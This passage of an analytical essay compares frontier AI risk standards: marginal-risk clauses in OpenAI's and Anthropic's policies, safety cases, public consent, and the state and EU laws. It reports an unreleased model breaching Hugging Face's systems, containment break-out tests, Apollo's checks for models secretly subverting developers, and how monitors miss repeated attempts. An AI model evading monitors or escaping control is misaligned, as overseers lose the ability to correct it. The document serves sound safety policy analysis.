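The recruiting story is plausible, but it comes from the company whose strategy it supports. It also concerns practices that rivals could easily copy, so it is weaker evidence that having a lead would let a company persuade them to accept an expensive delay. The argument also has no obvious limit, since a developer in a close race can nearly always say that holding back would reduce its influence. A company that relies on this argument should at least state what it expects to achieve with its influence, so that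 outsiders can later check whether it did.

### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Before deploying a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold in one of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

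OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, but it would first:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
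- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the changes to OpenAI's framework divided safety experts. It read the clause as allowing OpenAI to consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk".

The conditions, particularly the promise to tell the public, are better than an unqualified right to match competitors, but they may restrain OpenAI less than they appear to. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The third condition tests marginal risk against a baseline that now includes the rival's model, so OpenAI could also argue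 that the overall risk had barely increased because attackers already had an easier option.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by the start of December, so the April 2025 clause remains the latest known version.

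OpenAI's recent conduct has been stricter than the clause requires. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

Meta instead uses comparison to define its risk levels. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 relied on uplift, meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to carry out a harmful task. A model counted as "high" risk if it gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario, and as "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" one. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that enabled an attack could fall outside the critical level if other tools already enabled the same attack.

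### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic used to make a safety commitment that did not depend on what its competitors did. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures keep the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

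Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July, the latest version found, attributes the change to a collective action problem. The total danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

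The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry. It commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of the company's research staff or cause a dramatic acceleration of AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
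| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds those competitors' reduction of risk |

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could implement at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

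Neither promise to delay applies in a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when commercial pressure is strongest and a binding promise would be most useful. Anthropic can reply that this is also when stopping unilaterally would achieve least. That reply is fair for misuse if the careless rival's model is an adequate substitute, but much less so for the danger that Anthropic's own model escapes control.

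The policy does restrict how the company may argue from marginal risk. Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. If it believes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share is limited, it must publish:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
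- how that comparison affected its decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

When marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, must all approve the risk report. These rules make reasoning from marginal risk visible and harder to adopt casually. They don't set a level of absolute risk at which Anthropic must stop even if its own share of the risk is small.

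Firstpost described the change as weakening one of Anthropic's cornerstone safety pledges. In November, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that criticism was mounting from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally. Anthropic answers that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which it clarified in version 3.1 (Anthropic, 2026).

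Anthropic has since used that freedom. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November and also delayed training its next one. Its share price rose on the news, which is slight evidence that caution need not ruin a company financially. But a freedom to pause gives outsiders much less assurance than a promise to pause, because they cannot hold the company to it when pausing becomes more expensive.

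### How small additions accumulate

Even if every developer measures honestly, comparing each model with the last can allow total risk to climb while every step looks small. Ziosi and colleagues credit this "boiling frog" objection to Alaga and Chen. If risk starts at *R*<sub>0</sub> and each release adds a fraction *g* to the level left by the previous one, then after *n* releases it is

$$R_n = R_0(1+g)^n$$

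If each release adds 10% to the existing risk, the risk has doubled by the eighth release and is about 6.7 times its starting level after 20 (1.1<sup>20</sup>). Five developers that each released four models a year would make 20 releases in a year, and each could truthfully report that each of its models added only 10% to the risk that already existed.

The calculation shows that a rule limiting each addition to 10% would permit a sevenfold increase in risk, but it does not predict one. The 10% is an assumption. Some releases may add nothing because attackers simply switch from older models, and better defences may lower the risk between releases.

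An obvious remedy is to hold the baseline constant. Anthropic's policy does something like this for novel biological and chemical weapons, where the test is whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what the team would have without the model, so later releases cannot make the expertise look less scarce.

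A fixed baseline stops total risk from climbing only if the developer compares it with the combined effect of all the models released so far. Under a standard that allows a 10% increase, 20 models judged separately could each add 10% of the original risk and together triple the total. If the developer counts their effects together, a first release that adds 10% uses up the whole allowance.

| Rule | Risk after 1 release | After 10 | After 20 |
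|---|---|---|---|
| Each release may add 10% to the level left by the last | 1.1 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| Each release may add 10% of the original level | 1.1 times | 2 times | 3 times |
| All releases together may add 10% of the original level | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Only the last rule, a cap on total risk, reliably solves the problem. But it requires someone to divide the allowance among companies, estimate the combined risk from all their models, and enforce the cap against developers in other countries. Koessler and colleagues worry about a related failure, in which companies include the models they expect from competitors in the comparison, and each behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

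A cap on total risk also causes problems once it has been exceeded. If one reckless release takes the world over the limit, a strict cap forbids every later model, including a careful one that adds almost no risk. An exception for small additions would let total risk start rising again. Because a cap is a fixed limit, adopting one means giving up marginal risk as the test of acceptability. Marginal risk would still be useful for the narrower purpose of estimating what one company could achieve by holding back.

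### What one developer's share leaves out

Given its rivals' models, the hypothetical deployment adds 1 in 50,000 to the yearly probability of the event instead of 1 in 10,000, so 80% of the danger would exist without it. A comparative standard would probably permit this addition of 0.2 expected deaths a year, though this is uncertain because the standard doesn't define how small an addition must be. The addition is still 20 times the limit of 1 in a million obtained by extending HSE's benchmark.

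A developer that counts only the risk its model adds should also count only the benefit it adds. If rivals sell similar models, many of its customers could buy from them instead. If 80% of the $2 billion benefit would have existed anyway, the release adds $400 million a year. That still far exceeds the $2.6 million value of 0.2 expected deaths, but comparing the full $2 billion with only the added risk would overstate the benefit of release fivefold.

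The standard also leaves some of the risk uncounted. Suppose there is just one rival, with an identical model. One model alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk and the second adds a further 1 in 50,000, so together they cause 1.2 expected deaths a year. Withdrawing either model alone would prevent only 0.2 of these deaths, so each developer counts only 0.2, for a total of 0.4. Neither counts the remaining 0.8, although withdrawing both models would prevent those deaths too.

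The same thing happens with the further safeguard. Against a baseline without such models, ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10 requires it. With the rival's model on sale, most of the attackers it stops would go to the rival. If it halves the marginal risk, it prevents only 0.1 expected deaths a year for $40 million, or $400 million per death, and ALARP no longer requires it even with that factor. If both developers paid for the safeguard and it halved their combined risk, they would prevent 0.6 expected deaths a year for $80 million. That is about $133 million per death, a third of what either would pay acting alone.

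## Proof of safety by the developer and consent by the public

Under the most demanding standard, a developer has to show that its system is safe enough, however reckless its rivals are. Supporters of this standard usually also want the public to consent to the remaining risk. These demands are separate, because a well-informed public could reject a risk that the developer had proved to be tiny, or accept one that nobody had proved to be small.

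### Who has to prove it

Suppose a regulator caps the yearly risk from the hypothetical deployment at 1 in 10,000, which is also the central estimate. The true risk could be a tenth of that or ten times as much, so neither the regulator nor the developer can prove whether it exceeds the cap. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer may release the system if the regulator must prove that it is too dangerous, but not if the developer must prove that it is safe enough.

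The usual reason for placing the burden of proof on the developer is that it runs the tests, holds the results and profits from the release. If a lack of evidence of danger counted in its favour, the developer would have a reason not to look for any. Delaying a harmless model is also easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one, because the developer can still release the harmless model a year late, but nobody can undo an event that kills 10,000 people.

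However, meeting this burden can delay deployment, and each month of delay costs the public about $170 million in lost benefits. At $13 million per death prevented, that is equivalent to about 13 deaths, whereas the system adds one expected death a year. Anyone who trusts those figures will think a long wait for proof is not worthwhile. Defenders of the burden can answer that the estimate of one death comes from the developer, and that a society may reasonably pay extra to avoid a single huge disaster.

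### The parts of a safety case

A developer would normally try to meet the burden with a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the method to industries such as energy and transport, where companies used to show safety by following detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not make companies examine the safety of a whole system. A safety case has four parts:

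- The claim states what "safe enough" means, for example that the risk is below a certain level.
- The argument breaks the claim into smaller claims that together imply it.
- The evidence supports each of the smaller claims.
- The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access and which safeguards are running.

Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. A list of the tests the developer ran is therefore not enough. If the developer shows that it followed its own safety framework, it also has to explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

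Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. In the sketch, the developer claims that the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million a year. The developer argues that the model lacks the ability, because experts identify the capabilities it would need and tests show that it has none of them. The case allows for a year of improvement in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must write a new one. The sketch only illustrates the format, and Buhl and colleagues don't claim that such a case would be sound.

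A developer can no longer argue from inability once its model has the dangerous ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that this had happened at OpenAI in cybersecurity. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to establish either reliably for much more dangerous systems.

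### A safety case for the invented deployment

The hypothetical developer has to argue from its safeguards, since its model can contribute to the event. Suppose it adopts the limit of 1 in a million a year, extended from HSE's benchmark, and calculates the risk as

$$\text{yearly risk} = \text{attempts} \times \text{share that get past the safeguards} \times \text{added chance of success}$$

The central estimate might assume that groups make ten attempts a year, that one in ten gets past the safeguards, and that the model's help then adds an average of 1 in 10,000 to a group's chance of success. Multiplying these figures gives an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

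| Part | What the developer would write | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system adds less than 1 in a million a year to the probability of the event | The developer's own central estimate is 100 times higher |
| Argument | Few groups try, the safeguards stop most of them, and the rest gain little | The groups that get past the safeguards may also gain the most |
| Evidence | Intelligence on attempts, simulated attacks on the safeguards, trials with novices | Real attackers may be more skilled and persistent than testers and volunteers |
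| Scope | Access through the developer's servers for one year, with the planned safeguards | A thief who copies the model can run it without them |

The weakness in the argument could make the developer's estimate much too low. Suppose nine of the ten groups are incompetent and would gain nothing from the model, while the tenth is skilled and would gain 1 in 1,000. The average gain is still 1 in 10,000. But if the skilled group is the one that gets past the safeguards, the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times what the developer calculated.

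Even without that problem, the case fails on the developer's own estimate. The developer could fix this by improving the safeguards until only 1 attempt in 1,000 got through. Showing this would take about 3,000 independent, realistic attacks without a success, which is feasible except that realistic attacks are hard to make. The developer could also narrow the scope by selling access only to vetted customers. If vetting kept out 99 of every 100 groups, the claim would hold on the same figures. The developer would lose some of the $2 billion in benefits but might get a version of the system to market.

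The verdict depends on a limit that must come from outside the safety case. Extending the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch in proportion to the number of deaths would give 1 in 100 million for this event, a hundred times stricter than the developer's limit. A British plant operator might instead claim that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Proof of safety is therefore an incomplete standard. It must take its criterion from one of its rivals, and it adds a rule about who loses when the evidence is insufficient.

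The test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is vague because it requires safeguards to "sufficiently" minimise the risk. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject expert advice on which safeguards meet that test, so a safety case based on it can succeed at whatever level of risk the leadership considers sufficiently low.

### The author's interest in success

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, so they may look for evidence that it is safe instead of reasons it isn't. In the best-known example, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and officials had recently completed a safety case for the fleet, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

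Buhl and colleagues report that critics have long argued that safety cases give false assurance. Most practitioners think the method works, but there is little empirical evidence either way, partly because disasters are too rare to compare.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said in its guidelines for training that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

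*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines for training AI safely. Under them, a colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety case, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

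The dissent report is a good idea because it gives someone the job of finding what the authors missed. Individual vetoes also help, since a cautious reviewer doesn't have to win over a majority. But everyone with a veto works for the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a vast improvement on current practice.

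OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends safety review to the whole life of a model. A model needs a review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. Once a model has wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own good behaviour and the controls around it.

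OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review and oversee decisions. Outsiders could rely on this oversight more if a firm rule set out which decisions must go to these bodies.

### What outside reviewers can see

An outside reviewer has less reason than the company to want the safety case to succeed, but needs the company's permission to see the evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these firms can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

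Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, by testing four claims that resemble the middle of a safety case:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about detection supports the two before it, because failing to see subversion is reassuring only if the monitors would have seen it. If they catch each attempt with probability *d*, the chance that they miss all of *k* independent attempts is

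$$(1-d)^k$$

If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt to misbehave, a model that makes ten attempts has a 35% chance of never being caught. If they have a 90% chance, that falls to 1 in 10 billion. An assessor who cannot establish how good the monitors are therefore learns little from months without an incident.

Apollo can publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

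These terms are better than saying nothing, since readers will at least learn that something is missing, but readers still cannot check some conclusions for themselves. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

### Proposals to make proof compulsory

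In late November the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed rules for the whole industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in a 22 November essay for developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they need before crossing each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit, which can rise over time, on how far AI surpasses people, and a requirement that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

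They want to limit a system's abilities even if it does what its developers intend, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. OpenAI presents the limit as a way to preserve individual freedom and humanity's control over its own future.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the piece of text that actually comes next at each of *N* positions, its perplexity is

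$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

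Perplexity may be a poor basis for a legal limit, even though it is precise. Pachocki acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the limit. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

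Amodei's proposal of 30 November relies more on government. It outlines American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI, and a rule for pacing frontier development. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, and public agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests. The pacing rule would let the authorities block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

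The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the delay to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. A waiting period gives people time to gather evidence, but it puts no burden of proof on the developer because it ends whether or not the evidence is reassuring.

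The pacing rule could do so, depending largely on whether the company had to show that its safeguards had kept up or the agency had to show that they had not. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Under a strict burden of proof, the company would instead have to stop until it could show that continuing was safe.

Anthropic had published a more detailed framework in June that would require developers to show how they had reduced catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency (Anthropic, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the agency could block or delay a deployment. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

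OpenAI published its own governance proposal that month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure capabilities, define thresholds or set up the bodies that assess developers. This is a serious criticism, because a duty to prove safety means little until someone defines the test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could supply the missing methods, though the companies would then be helping to write the test they have to pass.

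Some critics think that even a well-designed test would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, a ban that no safety case could lift.

### The claim to a say

A surgeon with an excellent record still needs the patient's permission to operate. By the same reasoning, a developer that has proved that its system is very safe has not yet shown that it is entitled to expose people to the remaining risk.

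The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the most developed version of this argument in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He proposes that everyone has a prima facie right, meaning one that can be overridden, not to be put at risk by other people's actions. Someone who imposes a risk therefore owes the people exposed to it a justification, even if the risk is small and no harm results. On this view, a large benefit to customers does not by itself justify imposing the risk on everyone else.

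If the only acceptable justification were each person's consent, almost everything would be forbidden. Nobody could drive through a town without permission from every pedestrian. Suppose that the invented deployment exposes 100 million people and that each has only a one in a million chance of refusing. The probability that they all agree is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-100}$$

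which is practically zero. Unanimity would also let one person deprive everyone else of a medicine or a power supply, which is hard to defend as respect for people's rights.

Hansson accepts this objection. In *Informed Consent out of Context* (2006), he argues that the medical model does not transfer to decisions about whole groups, because it gives every individual a veto and asks people only to accept or reject a finished proposal. He would rather involve people while the plans can still change. His own criterion, which is on van de Poel's list, is that a risk must be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic is an example, because drivers endanger one another but nearly everyone benefits from roads.

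Frontier AI does not obviously meet this criterion. Most people whom a model endangers impose no comparable risk on its developer, and some will gain little from the model. A developer could come closer to meeting the criterion by sharing the benefits more widely, for example through cheap access to medical advice. But the criterion is loose enough that a company and its critics could both cite it in support of their positions, and somebody would still have to decide whether the system as a whole was fair.

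The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Scientific consensus is a broader requirement than a safety case, since the developer would have to convince scientists in general, not just its own reviewers. Strong public buy-in is a weaker requirement than unanimous consent, but the Statement does not specify how much support would be enough or who would measure it. It does not cover ordinary releases of less capable models.

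### What the public would tolerate

Surveys suggest that most Americans want more caution. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, and requiring proof of safety sounds attractive when the question does not mention the drawbacks.

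Gallup did include a tradeoff in a survey that year, asking more than 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This is better evidence that people would accept some delay, although the question combined catastrophic risk with the everyday issue of data security.

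Neither question includes a probability or a number of deaths, so the answers don't show whether people would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills 10,000. Asking them directly might not settle this, because few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. A more useful survey would describe the same risk in several ways, state the benefits, and check whether the answers stayed the same. Even then, a majority of respondents would only have reported an attitude, not authorised anyone to act on it.

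### Consent through representatives

Representative institutions can give that authorisation on citizens' behalf. This is a good reply to the claim that consent is impossible. It also returns part of the authority to legislators, as defenders of legal compliance wanted.

Under the consent standard, complying with the law is still not enough, because a legislature that has not addressed a danger has not consented to it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States. Democratic leaders have called for a bill, and their party takes control of both houses of Congress in January, but the White House may resist any bill.

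Legislators also need to know what they are agreeing to. A good safety case would give them that information, so the two demands support each other. Under OpenAI's guidelines, however, the safety case goes to internal oversight bodies and auditors. The guidelines promise public disclosure of investigations into serious incidents, but these come too late to inform a decision about whether to run the risk.

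Consent is harder to get from people in other countries. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but said the company did not know how to design a mechanism for this. Altman still wants society to decide, but no such mechanism exists yet. Congress represents about 4% of the world's population. An international agreement could represent more people, though some of the governments that signed it would not be democracies.

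The public has not consented to the hypothetical deployment. The developer has met its legal obligations, but no legislature has considered this risk. If one did, it might knowingly approve a risk of 1 in 10,000 in exchange for the $2 billion in benefits. The developer would then have the consent of its own country's public, but still no proof that the risk was below 1 in a million. If elected representatives are entitled to set the acceptable level of risk, the developer could revise its claim to match their decision. It would still have to show that the risk was no higher than 1 in 10,000, and its own estimates go as high as 1 in 1,000.

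## Whether present laws set a level of risk

Elected legislators may be entitled to decide how much risk the public accepts from frontier AI, but they have mostly not done so. The most developed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models come from California, New York, Illinois and the EU. None specifies how likely a disaster must be before a developer has to withhold a model.

The best argument for the legal-compliance standard is that a developer who obeys the law is carrying out a public decision about risk. That argument fails if the public's representatives have left the decision to the developer.

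### California's framework law

California's SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

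The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased models against theft. By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

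The Act requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards as part of the decision to deploy. It does not set the thresholds or forbid deployment if the review finds the safeguards inadequate. Any such prohibition would have to come from the developer's own framework.

SB 53 does define "catastrophic risk", and it would be easy to mistake the definition for a limit. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

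- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

California's definition determines which risks a company's framework has to cover, but not how much of them may remain. It starts at 50 deaths, as does HSE's benchmark for industrial accidents, but the benchmark also includes a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California's definition uses the word "material" instead of a frequency.

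The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failure to report a serious incident and failure to follow the company's own framework. The model in the invented deployment brings benefits of $2 billion a year, which is $1 million in less than five hours. If its developer had promised the $40 million safeguard in its framework and then left it out, the maximum penalty for one violation would be a fortieth of what the developer saved in a year. A court might count several violations, and the damage to the company's reputation could cost much more, but the penalty alone is a weak deterrent.

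### The bar that New York removed

New York nearly adopted a standard that a developer could violate regardless of what its own safety framework contained. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

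That prohibition will never take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed with the legislature to change it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending law (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the whole original article and replaces it with one that closely follows California's law. It also moves the original law's starting date to 1 January 2027, the day the repeal takes effect.

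Hochul's objection had some force, because a developer could not have known in advance whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people was unreasonable. But the original wording imposed an open-ended duty, like the one in *Kalkar*, that would have let a judge, who is independent of the developer, decide. The amendment made the law more predictable largely by removing the need to decide whether a risk was unreasonable.

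The new version is somewhat stricter than California's in other ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and the company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. This requirement is more like a registration than a licence, since the contents listed in the Act are the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue rules and may consider further reporting requirements. It could use these powers to obtain much better information about risk, but it would find it harder to justify a limit on risk, because the article it implements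 contains none.

### What the auditors in Illinois will check

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law uses the same definitions as the other two state laws but also requires a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as the law's most significant difference, because neither California nor New York requires one.

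Both states considered audits but did not require them. California's expert working group recommended them, and the first draft of New York's bill included them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Without audits, enforcement depends heavily on whether violations happen to come to light. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to find out who is breaking the law.

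The Illinois rules protect reasonably well against an auditor who would yield to the company. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result of the audit. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the company has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets.

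The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors a narrow task. Their report covers whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. If a company scrupulously applied a reckless limit, the auditor would have to report that it had complied. Elsewhere the Act refers to audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", so an auditor might also look for errors in the risk estimate. But the auditor would still have only the company's own criteria to compare the corrected estimate with.

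### The European rules

The EU's rules cover more companies than the American ones and constrain them more. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises them for staff at AI companies. A company has to meet the AI Act's safety requirements if a model it deploys in the EU was trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure, unless the European AI Office grants it a waiver. Unlike the duties in Article 9, these requirements apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whatever customers use them for.

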